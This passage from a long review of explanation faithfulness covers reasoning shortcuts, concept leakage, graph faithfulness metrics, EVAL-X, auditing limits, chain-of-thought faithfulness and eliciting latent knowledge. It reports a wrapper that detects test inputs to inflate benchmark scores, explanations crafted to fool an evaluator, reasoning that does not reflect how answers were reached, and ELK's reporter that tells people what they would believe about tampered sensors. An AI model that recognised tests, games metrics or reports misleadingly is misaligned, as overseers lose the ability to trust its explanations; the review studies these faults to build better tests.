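| Concept labels for two of them | 3 |
| Concept labels for all three | 1 |
| Separate processing of lights and pedestrians | 1 |

Labelling the concepts is the most direct remedy and the most expensive. In the worst case, an extractor can fit the labelled combinations of concepts and still get the others wrong, and 21 yes-or-no concepts have up to 2,097,152 combinations. The labels may also be inaccurate. In BDD-OIA, annotators often marked the concepts needed for a left turn as absent when they were present, and the labels did not help with that action. Designers can use a large pretrained model to produce the labels instead, but such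 models sometimes misidentify even basic concepts.

Separate processing requires no extra labels, but someone has to isolate the objects first. This is easy for two digits side by side but hard for a street scene, where the designers need boxes drawn around the objects or another model to find them. Separate processing can also leave shortcuts in place. If the task is to decide whether two bits differ, an extractor that processes them separately can still read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 and still answer correctly.

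A second task helps if its rules distinguish cases that the first task's rules treat the same. The emergency rule distinguishes a red light from a pedestrian, but not a pedestrian alone from a pedestrian at a red light, so four mappings remain possible. In the 2023 experiments, the Semantic Loss model trained only on addition had a label score of 99.5 and a concept score of 0.0. Training jointly on addition and multiplication raised the label score to 100.0 and the concept score to 99.8.

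However, the overview overstates its case when it says that sums and products rule out every reading except the intended one in its toy example. Swapping 4 and 5 changes neither their sum nor their product, and the same holds for swapping 2 and 3.

Reconstruction requires a second network to redraw the input from the concepts and separate variables for style, such as handwriting. If the extractor assigns the same concepts to two different situations, the second network lacks the information to redraw the right one. This rules out the 21 mappings that merge situations, but not the six that only rearrange them. Redrawing a street scene is also far harder than redrawing a digit. On MNIST-EvenOdd, adding reconstruction alone left the concept scores at 0.1 or below for all three systems.

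No single remedy solved that task. DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks did best with concept labels combined with a term that encourages the model to use all the digits, and DeepProbLog also needed reconstruction. The Semantic Loss model never scored above 61.5, probably because the separate network that predicts its labels can compensate for bad concepts.

Designers can also check in advance whether the rules allow shortcuts. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) treats this as a constraint problem and uses a logic solver to search for a second assignment of meanings to the concepts that also satisfies the rules. Testing only whether two concepts can be swapped would miss some shortcuts. Suppose three outputs stand for 0, 1 and 2, and the rules require only that each is one more than the last, with 0 following 2.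 Swapping any two values breaks the rules, but raising all three by one, so that 2 becomes 0, still satisfies them.

Takemura and colleagues prove that a designer needs at least log_r(k + 1) answers about true concept values, rounded up, to single out the intended mapping, where k is the number of alternatives the search finds and r is the number of possible concept values. By default they consider only one-to-one mappings. Six of the car's 27 mappings are one-to-one, and log₄ 6 is about 1.3, so the designer must ask about at least two situations. Asking about two "stop" situations is enough. If the extractor may also merge situations, all 27 mappings are possible and the designer must ask about three.

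Deciding whether a rule set is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, and finding the smallest repair is NP-hard, so no known method does either quickly in every case. The analysis also requires the designer to know the rules and the intended mapping, which is reasonable for a neuro-symbolic predictor but not for a model that learns its own rules.

If shortcuts remain, a model can at least be made uncertain about the affected concepts. A method called bears trains several extractors, encourages them to find different solutions, and averages their outputs. If one extractor labels a pedestrian as a red light and another does not, the average is uncertain. An equal mixture of all 27 mappings would give "red light" and "pedestrian" a probability of 2/3 each whenever the car had to stop. The car would still stop every time, but the explanation would show uncertainty about the reason. According to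 the overview, five to ten extractors are enough in practice. But agreement among them is weaker evidence than disagreement, since they may all have learned the same shortcut.

### When the last step is learned

A concept bottleneck model allows more workable concept mappings, because training can adapt the inference step to whatever the concepts mean. Without concept labels, any of the four reports could stand for a clear road, leaving the other three available for "stop". The car then has 4 × 27 = 108 workable mappings instead of 27.

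The rule can also be wrong. In an example from the overview, a model has to decide whether the sum of two digits is odd, but the training data never combine an even first digit with an odd second one. The model could code odd digits as 1 and even digits as 0, then subtract the second code from the first. This rule fits all the training data but outputs −1 for the missing combination. Labels for the concepts would not reveal the mistake, because the codes for odd and even are correct.

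Designers of concept bottleneck models usually train on concept labels, which should keep "red light" close to its ordinary meaning. But the extractor outputs scores between 0 and 1, and the inference step can use small differences between them. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei et al., 2021) showed that learned concept scores carry information beyond the concepts they are named after. Researchers call this leakage.

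An invented example shows how a model can reduce its loss on the action by using the score for one concept to signal something else. Suppose the car must also stop for roadworks barriers, which are not on its list of concepts, and that half of the images without a red light or a pedestrian contain a barrier. If the concepts were strictly yes or no, the model would have to treat all of these images alike, and its average log loss on the action for them would be at least 0.69. With fractional scores, the extractor can give "red light" a score of 0.10 when there is a barrier and 0.01 when there is not, and the inference step can stop the car whenever the score is above 0.05. The log loss on the concept "red light" rises from 0.01 to about 0.11 on the images with a barrier, but the loss on the action can fall almost to zero.

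Both scores round to "no red light", which is true. The model therefore has perfect concept accuracy and perfect label accuracy, but its explanation for stopping at a barrier is that there was no red light and no pedestrian.

The obvious remedy is to round the scores before the inference step receives them. In this example, rounding would block the leak and make the model wrong on half of the images in question, which would at least show that the list of concepts is incomplete. With a longer list, an extractor could still pass on extra information by reporting a few concepts falsely, though this would lower its concept accuracy somewhat. Mahinpei and colleagues found that natural remedies did not fully prevent leakage.

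Another option is to represent the extra information separately. CBM-AUC, a comparison model in the 2023 experiments on BDD-OIA, learns unnamed features alongside the named concepts and predicts from both. It scored 70.8 on the actions and 62.1 on the concepts, close to the best result on each. The drawback is that every prediction depends partly on the unnamed features.

### A wrong word and an irrelevant item

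The car that reports "red light" whenever it has to stop also does so when shown a pedestrian. If someone changed that report to "no red light", the rule would output "go", so the prediction depends on the stated concept. The pedestrian in the image also caused the report. Only the label "red light" misleads the reader, and the explanation would be true if the label were "red light or pedestrian".

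In a degenerate explanation such as the violet node, the prediction also depends on the stated item. That item is named correctly, but it played no part in working out the label.

The two faults can be very similar. Three of the car's 26 shortcuts give the same report in all three "stop" situations. In these cases the extractor makes the whole decision and the rule only repeats it, much as the predictor repeats the extractor's answer in label encoding. The accurate name for such a concept is "must stop", and "it stopped because it must stop" explains nothing. The resemblance is even closer with leakage, because a barrier is as unrelated to the name "red light" as the count of blue nodes is to a violet node.

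Renaming the concepts after training rarely helps, even when a designer has some concept labels to check the model's reports against. For the car, exchanging the two names repairs only one of the 26 shortcuts, the one that swaps red lights and pedestrians. In the others, at least one output stands for something like "a red light or a pedestrian, but not both", or merges situations that renaming cannot separate.

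## How faithfulness is tested and what the tests miss

A wrong concept in an explanation is easy to detect if images are labelled for that concept, such as whether they contain a red light. Highlighted words, pixels or nodes are harder to check because they are meant to show what the model used, and no data set has labels for that.

### Agreement with human annotations

The simplest test compares a model's highlights with the parts of the input that people marked as relevant. But these annotations record what a person would rely on, and a model can highlight the same parts while relying on different ones. Azzolin and colleagues trained graph networks on digits with coloured corners. The networks highlighted the digit, but their predictions depended on the colour.

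Comparing explanations with human annotations can also give a faithful explanation a low score. If an X-ray classifier depends on a marker in the corner and its heat map highlights that marker, the heat map has no overlap with a radiologist's outline of the lungs. High agreement is therefore evidence only that an explanation is plausible. It would be evidence of faithfulness if we already knew that the model used the same features as the annotators, but then the test would be largely unnecessary.

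According to Azzolin and colleagues, researchers have usually checked whether a faithfulness test works by comparing its scores with human-defined correct explanations, or by confirming that the scores get worse as explanations become more random. Neither method shows whether the test would reject an explanation known to be unfaithful.

### Sufficiency and necessity scores

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, examine ERASER, a benchmark for text models that scores explanations for sufficiency and necessity. Write f(ŷ | x) for the probability that a model gives to its predicted label ŷ on the input x, and e for the words it highlights. With the signs chosen so that higher is better, the scores are

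sufficiency = f(ŷ | e alone) − f(ŷ | x)

comprehensiveness = f(ŷ | x) − f(ŷ | x without e)

Comprehensiveness measures how necessary the words highlighted by an explanation are to the model's prediction. If a model rates a film review as positive with a probability of 0.7, and the probability falls to 0.4 when the highlighted words are removed, the comprehensiveness is 0.3. Researchers apply the same idea to written reasoning when they alter a sentence of it and check whether the answer changes.

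Graphs allow more kinds of change, and each has its own metrics:

- Removing the rest (Fid−). The model runs on the explanation alone, and its answer should stay the same.
- Removing the explanation (Fid+). The model runs on whatever remains, and its answer should change.
- Deleting edges. RFid− deletes each edge outside the explanation with a probability of 90%, and the answer should stay the same. RFid+ and Nec delete edges inside the explanation, and the answer should change.
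- Swapping the rest (Suf). The explanation stays in place, but everything else comes from another graph with the same label. The answer should stay the same.

One further metric, CF, replaces the relevance scores with random ones and passes them to the predictor, whose answer should change.

### How the green node passes

Take a graph with nine red nodes and four blue ones. The hand-written model for the coloured-node task answers "no" and gives the green node as its reason. This explanation is as unfaithful as an explanation can be, but it passes all four kinds of test:

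1. Remove everything except the green node. The graph now has no red nodes and no blue ones. A tie counts as "no", so the extractor selects the green node again and the answer stays the same.
2. Delete edges. The model only counts nodes, so the answer stays the same.
3. Swap the rest for that of another "no" graph. Red still equals or outnumbers blue there, so the answer stays the same.
4. Remove the green node. The extractor has nothing to select, and the predictor outputs 0.5. The answer has changed, so the green node counts as necessary.

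Requiring an explanation to be both sufficient and necessary does not help, because the green node meets both requirements. The violet node fails only the first test. If it is the only node left, blue no longer outnumbers red, so the model stops answering "yes".

Azzolin and colleagues conclude that necessity metrics are unsuitable for finding this fault. If a model encodes the label in the node it selects, its predictor depends on that code, so destroying the code changes the answer even if the node is irrelevant.

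### A benchmark of explanations known to be unfaithful

Faithfulness metrics can be tested on models deliberately trained to give irrelevant explanations. Azzolin and colleagues trained such models and applied eight metrics to them, allowing each metric up to 50 changes per graph. A sufficiency metric rejected an explanation if any of the changes altered the prediction or made it highly uncertain. A necessity metric rejected an explanation if it could be changed without altering the prediction. Since all the explanations were meant to be irrelevant, a good metric should reject nearly all of them.

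The table gives the percentage of explanations rejected, as a range over the three architectures GSAT, DIR and SMGNN. The last row gives results for a new test that Azzolin and colleagues propose. A dash means the explanations contained no edges to delete.

| Test | Coloured graphs | MNIST patches | Molecules | Short texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the rest (Fid−) | 12–32 | 65–93 | 21–70 | 8–51 |
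| Remove the explanation (Fid+) | 15–27 | 38–58 | 4–5 | 9–44 |
| Delete edges outside it (RFid−) | 0–11 | 99 | 70–75 | 4–14 |
| Delete edges inside it (RFid+) | – | 61–75 | 61–65 | – |
| Delete edges inside it (Nec) | – | 44–55 | 53–57 | – |
| Swap the rest (Suf) | 0–3 | 99 | 99 | 7–14 |
| Randomise the scores (CF) | 5–50 | 91–95 | 55–69 | 23–42 |
| Extension Sufficiency Test (EST) | 48–49 | 100 | 94–97 | 49–62 |

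On the coloured graphs, swapping the rest of the graph and deleting edges exposed almost no unfaithful explanations, as in the hand-worked example. Removing the rest of the graph exposed fewer than that example suggests. The hand-written model would fail this test on the roughly half of graphs where it gives the violet node as its explanation, but the trained models failed on only 12% to 32%. A trained network has rarely if ever received a graph with a single node, so its answer to one may have little to do with its usual behaviour.

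A high percentage in the table does not necessarily mean that a test works well, since a test that rejected every explanation would score 100%. As a control, Azzolin and colleagues trained models to give explanations that contained enough to settle the answer. These marked all the nodes of the majority colour on the coloured graphs, and the whole digit and the patches next to it on MNIST. The swap test rejected 76% to 93% of these explanations on the coloured graphs and 35% to 86% on MNIST. Its 99% rejection rate for the irrelevant MNIST explanations is therefore weak evidence that it can tell good explanations from bad ones.

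The coloured graphs show why. Suppose the explanation is nine blue nodes, and the swap brings in the rest of a graph that had 60 blue nodes and 30 red ones. The blue nodes were that graph's explanation, so only the red ones are carried over. The new graph has nine blue nodes and 30 red ones, and the answer changes to "no".

### The Extension Sufficiency Test

Every metric in the older group allows one kind of change, and a model can give an irrelevant explanation that survives that kind. The Extension Sufficiency Test, or EST, instead covers every graph G′ between the explanation R and the full input G, meaning every graph that contains all of R and nothing from outside G:

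EST(R, G) = max over R ⊆ G′ ⊆ G of d( g(e(G)), g(e(G′)) )

The function d measures the distance between two predictions, so EST is the largest change in prediction that deleting nodes and edges outside the explanation can cause. The extractor runs again on each G′, because otherwise the test would miss a code. In the graph with nine red nodes and four blue ones, deleting six red nodes puts blue in the majority, so the answer becomes "yes" even though the green node is still there.

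Checking every G′ is feasible only for small graphs. If 100 nodes lie outside the explanation, there are about 10³⁰ ways to choose which of them to keep, before counting the edges. In practice, the test draws 50 random samples of G′. Each draw keeps the whole explanation and keeps each other node, then each remaining edge, with probability one half. The test uses the largest change across the draws, so it rejects the explanation if even one draw alters the prediction. Each draw requires another run of the model, so a test set of 500 graphs requires 25,000 runs.

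Limited sampling is probably a large part of why EST rejected only about half of the explanations on the coloured graphs. If nine nodes are blue and four are red, blue loses its lead in about 13% of random draws, so 50 draws are almost certain to include one that changes the answer. If 60 are blue and 30 are red, this happens in about one draw in 1,000, so 50 draws have only a 5% chance of leading EST to reject the explanation. As the number of draws grew towards 1,000, EST's rejection rate for GSAT on the coloured graphs rose to about 65%, while the other metrics either did not improve or levelled off at around 17%.

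EST also did better on models that had come to give irrelevant explanations during ordinary training. In the DIR run that gave the violet node as its explanation for "no", EST rejected 47% of the explanations, the test that deletes edges rejected 22%, and the test that removes the rest of the graph rejected none. On the digits with coloured corners, EST rejected 51% of SMGNN's explanations and 54% of GSAT's. The test that removes the rest of the graph did nearly as well there, but the one that deletes edges rejected none of SMGNN's explanations and 16% of GSAT's.

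### What EST gets wrong

A graph with half its nodes missing may be unlike anything in the training data, so the model's answer can change because the input is strange, even if the explanation was faithful. Azzolin and colleagues accept such false alarms for the sake of caution. They argue that without access to the model or the data distribution, nobody can tell whether the answer changed because the explanation was unfaithful or because the input was strange. In their control experiment, EST rejected only about 1% of the sufficient explanations on the coloured graphs and between 1% and 7% on MNIST. But those explanations were large, which left fewer nodes to delete, so the control is weak evidence of how often EST would reject a short, faithful explanation.

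The opposite error is to accept an explanation that contains too much, as EST did when GSAT marked every word of the short texts. EST would also accept an explanation made up of the violet node and all the red and blue ones, so a designer who selected models by EST alone would favour explanations with unnecessary parts. Azzolin and colleagues acknowledge that the test cannot detect redundancy.

They also prove that if EST could check every G′, it would accept any explanation that guarantees the prediction whatever else one deletes. Such an explanation is called a prime implicant explanation if no smaller part of it gives the same guarantee. An explanation that produces the same answer on its own, as the green node does, fails unless it also has that guarantee.

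This standard still has a gap, because EST only deletes nodes. A model that counts colours might be given a graph with nine blue nodes and four red ones. Any five of the blue nodes guarantee the answer "yes", because deletion can never leave more than four red nodes. None of these 126 sets of five contains a red node, although the model counted the red nodes as well. Adding five red nodes or recolouring a few blue ones would reveal that the model used both colours.

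### Models that recognise a test

Deleting words also creates unusual inputs, and Hsia and colleagues showed how a model can exploit this. They trained a detector to recognise whether an input is an ordinary text, a set of highlighted words, or a text with its highlighted words removed. In the last two cases, the detector also identifies which label the highlights belong to. They then built a wrapper that uses the detector and passes ordinary texts to an existing model. When the input is only the highlighted words, the wrapper outputs a probability of 1 for their label, and when it is the text without those words, the wrapper outputs 0 for that label.

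On film reviews, the model's F1 score stayed at 92.4 and its explanations did not change. Yet comprehensiveness for attention-based highlights rose from 0.18 to 0.89, while sufficiency hardly moved, from −0.11 to −0.09. The two scores trade off against each other, and their sum is at most 1.

| Highlights on film reviews | Sum of the two scores | Sum with the wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.07 | 0.80 |
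| Integrated gradients | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| LIME | 0.37 | 0.82 |
| Random words | −0.05 | 0.77 |

Random highlights with the wrapper therefore score about twice as high as the best genuine method without it. The wrapper is a deliberate trick, and this result doesn't show that ordinary training produces anything like it. But it does show that the scores depend on behaviour users never encounter, and that someone can alter this behaviour without changing any prediction or explanation on ordinary texts.

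### Retraining and ROAR

Hooker and colleagues (2019) proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain") to address the problem of unusual inputs. It alters the training and test data in the same way, then trains a new model on the altered training data. Because the new model has seen such inputs before, a drop in accuracy should reflect missing information rather than unfamiliar inputs.

Jethani and colleagues object that retraining on the selected inputs lets the new model learn whatever code the extractor uses. If a new model were trained on digit images with only L2X's one selected pixel visible, it could learn which pixel stands for which digit, as L2X's own predictor had, and could be about as accurate. An irrelevant pixel would then score as an excellent explanation. The version of the test that deletes the selected pixel would be less likely to give this false result, because the digit would still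 be visible and accuracy would stay high, which counts against the explanation.

Hsia and colleagues add another objection. A retrained model is no longer the model that anyone wanted to explain.

### EVAL-X

Jethani and colleagues' own solution is an evaluator that has had no chance to learn a code. During training, EVAL-X hides each feature with a probability of one half and learns to predict the true label from what remains. The objective is to maximise

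E[ log q(y | x masked by r) ], where each entry of r is 0 or 1 with equal probability

The mask r is random, so it carries no information about the input or the label. An evaluator trained with it can learn only from the values of the visible features. At the optimum, it outputs the true probability of each label given those values. To test an explanation, one passes the selected features to EVAL-X and compares EVAL-X's accuracy with that of the model's own predictor.

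This test exposed L2X's one-pixel code. On INVASE's explanations of the same digits, accuracy fell from 93.1% to 50.3%. Jethani and colleagues also built REAL-X, an explanation method whose predictor learns from random masks, as EVAL-X does, so that its extractor cannot develop a code with it. On REAL-X's explanations, accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 86.7%. The comparison favours REAL-X somewhat, since its predictor and the evaluator learn the same task in the same way.

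The guarantee holds at the optimum, which real training may not reach. A digit image has 784 pixels, and a random mask leaves about 392 of them visible and almost never fewer than 300. An evaluator trained on such masks is not trained on images with a single visible pixel, so its near-chance accuracy on L2X's pixels could reflect unfamiliar input as well as a lack of information. The conclusion about L2X still holds, because one pixel's value is not enough to identify ten digits with 96% accuracy. But a low EVAL-X score would be weaker evidence against other very short explanations. Jethani and colleagues compared EVAL-X with separate models trained on each subset of features and found that it performed similarly.

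### Label encoding that EVAL-X accepts

Hsia and colleagues tried to defeat EVAL-X with explanations that encode the label. They counted an explanation as encoding if it was generated with no access to the model beyond its predicted label. Their first method computes how much more often each word occurs in reviews with one label than in reviews with the other, then highlights the words in a review that most favour the predicted label. The prediction model was 92.5% accurate on film reviews. EVAL-X, given only the highlighted words, was 61.5% accurate with one word, 83.7% with ten, 89.4% with 20 and 92.4% with 100. Hsia and colleagues treated a drop of more than 10% as detection, so the encoding went undetected with ten or more words.

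EVAL-X measures how well the selected features support the label, which is different from whether the model used them. Hsia and colleagues also describe its purpose this way. A review that contains "dull" and "tedious" probably is negative, so EVAL-X is right to predict that label from those words, even if the model didn't use them. In Jacovi and Goldberg's fictional example, a model classifies a review as negative because of "Iran" and then highlights "disappointed". That explanation would do well on EVAL-X, and so would a heat map that highlighted diseased lungs while the classifier relied on a marker.

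The reply doesn't work against the second method, which looks for weaknesses in the evaluator. Anyone with a copy of EVAL-X can try each word in a review and highlight one that makes it output the predicted label, whether or not the word has anything to do with the review. Someone without a copy can train substitutes, because the procedure and the data are available. With four substitutes voting on each choice, the real evaluator reached 84.0% accuracy from a single highlighted word. Accuracy was less steady than with the first method, falling to 80.0% with ten words and rising to 91.0% with 100.

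### A definition of encoding

These results leave it unclear what a test for encoding should detect. *Explanations that Reveal All Through the Definition of Encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) extends EVAL-X. According to Azzolin and colleagues, its method uses two auxiliary models. One estimates the probability of each label from the visible values, as EVAL-X does. The other estimates the mutual information between the label and the mask, which records the inputs the extractor selected.

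In effect, an explanation encodes the label if knowing that the extractor selected certain inputs helps to predict the label even after one knows their values:

P(label | these values, and the extractor selected them) ≠ P(label | these values)

The green node fits this definition. If half of all graphs have the answer "yes", the presence of a green node leaves the probability of "yes" at 50%, because every graph has one. Knowing that the extractor selected that node lowers the probability to zero. The definition also covers words that do support the label. Suppose 80% of the reviews that contain "disappointed" are negative, and an extractor highlights this word only after it has classified a review as negative. If its classifications are nearly always right, nearly all the reviews with that highlight are negative, so the highlight adds information beyond the word's presence.

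A mask that predicts the label would not be enough by itself, because the positions of legitimately selected words can also correlate with the label. This is one reason to use both models.

Azzolin and colleagues doubt that this method can be used for graphs. Training the first model requires deleting nodes at random, which can change the correct answer in a counting task. A graph with nine blue nodes and four red ones might be left with two blue and three red but still carry the label "yes". This mismatch matters less if the model only has to estimate how likely each original label is, but an evaluator would still have to learn those probabilities accurately from a very large number of partial graphs.

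### What an outsider can check

EST and the older metrics require running the model on altered inputs, which neither a rejected job applicant nor a campaign group that collects applicants' letters can do. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) examines how much such outsiders can learn by pooling their information. The auditor in the paper receives n randomly drawn cases, each with the model's decision and the accompanying explanation.

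They treat an explanation of a decision on case x as a region R_x around x together with a simple rule g_x that is supposed to match the model f inside that region. For example, a company might tell an applicant that it rejects everyone with less than three years' experience and no degree. The auditor can then look for other applicants who fit the description and check whether the company rejected them too. Three quantities describe the problem:

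- The local loss of an explanation is the share of cases in its region where the rule and the model disagree, Pr[ g_x(x′) ≠ f(x′) | x′ in R_x ].
- The explainability loss is the share of explanations whose local loss is at least γ, a threshold that the auditor chooses. This is what the auditor wants to estimate.
- The locality λ is the probability that a random case falls in a given region, for the smallest region the explanations use.

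If a region covers one applicant in 10,000, an auditor with 1,000 applicants will usually find nobody else in it, and so can't tell whether the company made up the rule. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg show that pooling many weak checks across different regions doesn't solve this. They construct classifiers for which a handful of cases from a region gives no information about whether its explanation is good.

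Let ε be the larger of the two error tolerances the auditor allows. The lower bound states that for any auditor, there are a classifier and a set of explanations with locality λ for which the estimate is wrong at least a third of the time if

n ≤ c₀ / ( ε · λ^(1 − c₁ε) )

where c₀ and c₁ are constants. The number of cases needed therefore grows almost in proportion to 1/λ. A matching upper bound shows that a number of cases proportional to 1/λ, apart from logarithmic factors and terms that depend on the tolerances, is enough. The auditor splits the cases into two halves and uses the second half to check the explanations of the first.

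Whether an audit is feasible therefore depends on the size of the regions, which can be tiny in high dimensions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an example with data on three nested spheres in d dimensions, where the middle sphere belongs to one class and the inner and outer spheres to the other. For a point on the outer sphere, any explanation that uses a linear rule inside a ball either disagrees with the model on at least a sixth of its region or applies to a region with probability at most 3^(1−d). With 100 features, that probability is below 10⁻⁴⁷, and the lower bound on the number of cases an audit needs is about 10⁴⁰, using the constants from the proof and tolerances of 0.01.

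Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that users without access to the model can never guarantee that it is trustworthy. This goes a little further than their theorem, which covers the worst case. It shows that some classifier and some explanations defeat the auditor, but a particular company's may not. The spheres are also an invented example, and the framework leaves out Shapley values, a popular way to score features, because they do not come with a region. But for tables with few columns, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg think that Anchors, a method that looks for large regions, can give explanations that outsiders can audit.

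The violet node would be easy to catch in this framework if the model had to state it as a rule. "Graphs with a violet node get the answer 'yes'" covers every graph, so λ is 1, and a few examples are enough to refute it. A highlight alone doesn't state a rule that examples could refute. An earlier audit method by Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) checks whether cases with identical explanations receive identical predictions. Label encoding passes this check perfectly because the violet node always comes with "yes" and the green node with "no".

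Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg think the only way forward is to give the auditor more access, perhaps to the model's parameters or its training data. They say this could overcome the limit but do not prove it. Even permission to submit invented cases would help, because the auditor could create applicants inside a region instead of waiting for real ones to appear. But the invented applicants would have to resemble real ones, or a disagreement might be another false alarm. If they looked artificial enough, a dishonest company could also recognise them and answer differently, as Hsia and colleagues' wrapper does.

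## Language models: written reasoning and reports of what a model knows

Some language models receive a prompt P, write out reasoning C and then give an answer A. When developers train such models on problems with known answers, a program often scores only A, and training makes whatever preceded a correct answer more likely. These models still look easier to audit than a graph network that highlights one node, because anyone can read C.

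### What the score leaves open

A model of this kind defines a joint distribution over what it writes and what it answers:

p(C, A | P) = p(C | P) · p(A | P, C)

Its error rate depends only on how often A equals the correct answer y:

R = 1 − E[ p(A = y | P) ], where p(A | P) = Σ_C p(C | P) · p(A | P, C)

The sum runs over everything the model might write, so C drops out. Every joint distribution with the same p(A | P) has the same risk. Take three invented models and a prompt whose correct answer is "yes":

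| What the model writes | How it answers | Answer matches the reasoning | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| An argument for "yes" 90% of the time, for "no" 10% | It follows the argument | 100% | 90% |
| The same arguments | It ignores them and says "yes" 90% of the time | 82% | 90% |
| A recipe for soup | It says "yes" 90% of the time | – | 90% |

A reader would notice the soup and might notice the mismatches in the second row, but could not detect other cases from the text. If a model always gives the same answer to a prompt, it may have computed that answer before writing anything, then written an argument for it that it did not use in answering. Its transcripts could be identical to those of a model that worked out the answer in writing.

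The equality is exact for the error rate and for a reward of 1 per correct answer. But if log loss on the answer is computed after one sampled piece of reasoning, a model whose reasoning is sometimes wrong can lower that loss by giving answers that don't depend on the reasoning. The average of −log p(y | P, C) is never lower than −log p(y | P), and the two are equal only if the reasoning makes no difference to the probability of the right answer. In the table, the second model's loss is about 0.105 on every attempt, while the first model's loss is infinite whenever its reasoning supports "no", because it then gives "yes" a probability of zero.

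Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, trace a wide range of faults in language models to scoring each output separately. Supervised training adds up log-probabilities of single examples, and reinforcement learning averages a reward over single outputs. But whether a model describes itself faithfully depends on how several of its outputs relate to each other. If a model states that it would refuse one request but grant another, the only way to check is to give it both requests. Pres, Li and colleagues propose adding a term to the objective that scores a model's outputs on a group of related inputs together. They accept that ordinary training might produce this consistency with enough data, but think developers are close to exhausting the data they can easily obtain.

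The argument from risk is looser for language models than for the coloured graphs. Nobody has shown that a language model reaches the lowest possible risk on any realistic range of prompts. Developers also begin with a model trained to predict human text word by word, and in most human text the arguments bear on their conclusions. Rewarding correct answers neither discourages nor enforces such relevant arguments. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, without first giving it worked examples. Young (2026) notes in *Why Models Know But Don't Say* that the model's reasoning mixed languages and was hard to read.

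### The path through the reasoning

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, describe the problem as a choice between two paths. In P → C → A, whatever matters in the prompt reaches the answer through the reasoning. In P → A, it goes straight to the answer. They set three conditions for faithful reasoning:

- Sufficiency: H(A | C) is low, so the reasoning leaves little uncertainty about the answer.
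- Completeness: I(P; A | C) is close to zero, so the prompt adds almost nothing about the answer once one has the reasoning.
- Necessity: changing the reasoning changes the answer.

Suppose a prompt contains an arithmetic problem and the sentence "A Stanford professor guessed 42". The model writes an ordinary calculation, never mentions the guess and answers 42. If changing the guess to 57 also changes the answer to 57, while the calculation stays much the same, then the calculation is not a complete explanation of the answer.

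Written reasoning can meet all three conditions without showing how the model reached its answer. The reasoning might be the single word "yes", which the answer then copies. That word determines the answer, the prompt adds nothing to it, and changing it changes the answer. This is the simplest form of label encoding, because the model does all the computation between P and C. The reasoning might also repeat the question word for word, with the model answering from the copy. The model then does all the computation between C and A, where readers can't follow it.

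Jia and colleagues also built ways to measure the three conditions without planting a hint. One compares how sensitive the answer is to small changes in the prompt and in the reasoning. To validate the measures, they used two models whose reasoning had already been judged by four other language models. The judges found that the reasoning admitted to following a hint in 89.4% of cases for Qwen3-8B and 54.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B. The sensitivity measures ranked the two models in the same order, but a measure based on blocking the answer's access to the reasoning reversed it. With only two models, though, any measure has an even chance of getting the order right by chance alone.

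### The diamond in the vault

Developers could score a model's statements about itself as well as its answers, but someone would have to know which statements are right. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why that is hard. It describes a hypothetical model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will record, and a planner that searches for actions whose predicted recordings look good to people. Some of those actions would tamper with the cameras. The model's internal state may then represent the tampering even though the predicted footage shows nothing wrong.

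In the standard example, an automated vault guards a diamond, using plans too complicated for people to follow. Developers add a reporter, a component trained on human-labelled cases to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" from the predictor's internal state. At least two kinds of reporter fit those labels. A direct translator gives the answer contained in the predictor's internal state, while a human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the footage and gives that answer.

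| What happens | Footage shows | Person's label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | A diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | An empty stand | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it and puts a photograph in front of the camera | A diamond | Yes | No | Yes |

If the training data contain only the first two kinds of case, both reporters have zero error. If the third kind makes up 1% of the data and fools the people who label it, the human simulator still has zero error but the direct translator has an error of 1%, so choosing the reporter with the lower error selects the wrong one. The two situations correspond to the technician's stamp and the doctor's stamp. Labellers with more time or better tools would catch more thefts, but a simulator of those labellers would fit their labels too.

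*Prizes for ELK proposals* describes this using Bayes nets, which are networks of variables linked by probabilities. The predictor and the person each have their own network. A direct translator maps the predictor's variables onto the person's. A human simulator carries over only the observations, then infers everything else with the person's network. The two networks may divide up the world so differently that nobody knows how to construct a direct translator.

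One proposed remedy is to penalise reporters that would work with many different predictors. A human simulator needs only the predicted footage, so it should work with any predictor that produces the same footage, whereas a direct translator depends on how one particular predictor stores its information. The Alignment Research Center, which published the 2021 report, gives a counterexample in *ELK prize results*. A reporter could first test whether the predictor works as expected, then simulate the person if it does and behave inconsistently if it does not. This reporter would work only with its own predictor, so the penalty would not apply to it.

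Other proposals rely on the fact that a human simulator must contain a model of people. They would penalize a reporter that proved useful for predicting people's answers on additional tasks. The Center replies that training could produce a simulator with scrambled workings, which does badly on those tasks and so avoids the penalty. A preference for simple or fast reporters would not exclude it. If simulating a person is much simpler and faster than translating, a scrambled simulator is still simpler and faster than a translator.

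These counterexamples describe reporters that could exist, but like the theorem about graph networks, they don't show that training would find them. Some predictors may also not have beliefs definite enough to report. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a later approach that tries to do without a translation. Developers would start from cases in which the diamond really stayed, and learn which internal mechanism normally leads the model to predict a visible diamond. They would then flag as suspicious any new case in which a different mechanism led to the same prediction. This requires less than an honest report, but it might also flag a harmless change, such as a new camera.

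### Hints that go unmentioned

Tests on existing language models are cruder. Most of them plant a cue in the prompt and check whether the reasoning mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, credits the method to Turpin and colleagues (2023), who added biasing features to prompts from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning questions. These features included an answer attributed to an authority and worked examples whose correct options followed a positional pattern. They systematically shifted the models' answers without appearing in the reasoning. Lanham and colleagues (2023) instead cut the reasoning short, added mistakes to it or paraphrased it, and found that the effect on Claude models' answers varied substantially between tasks.

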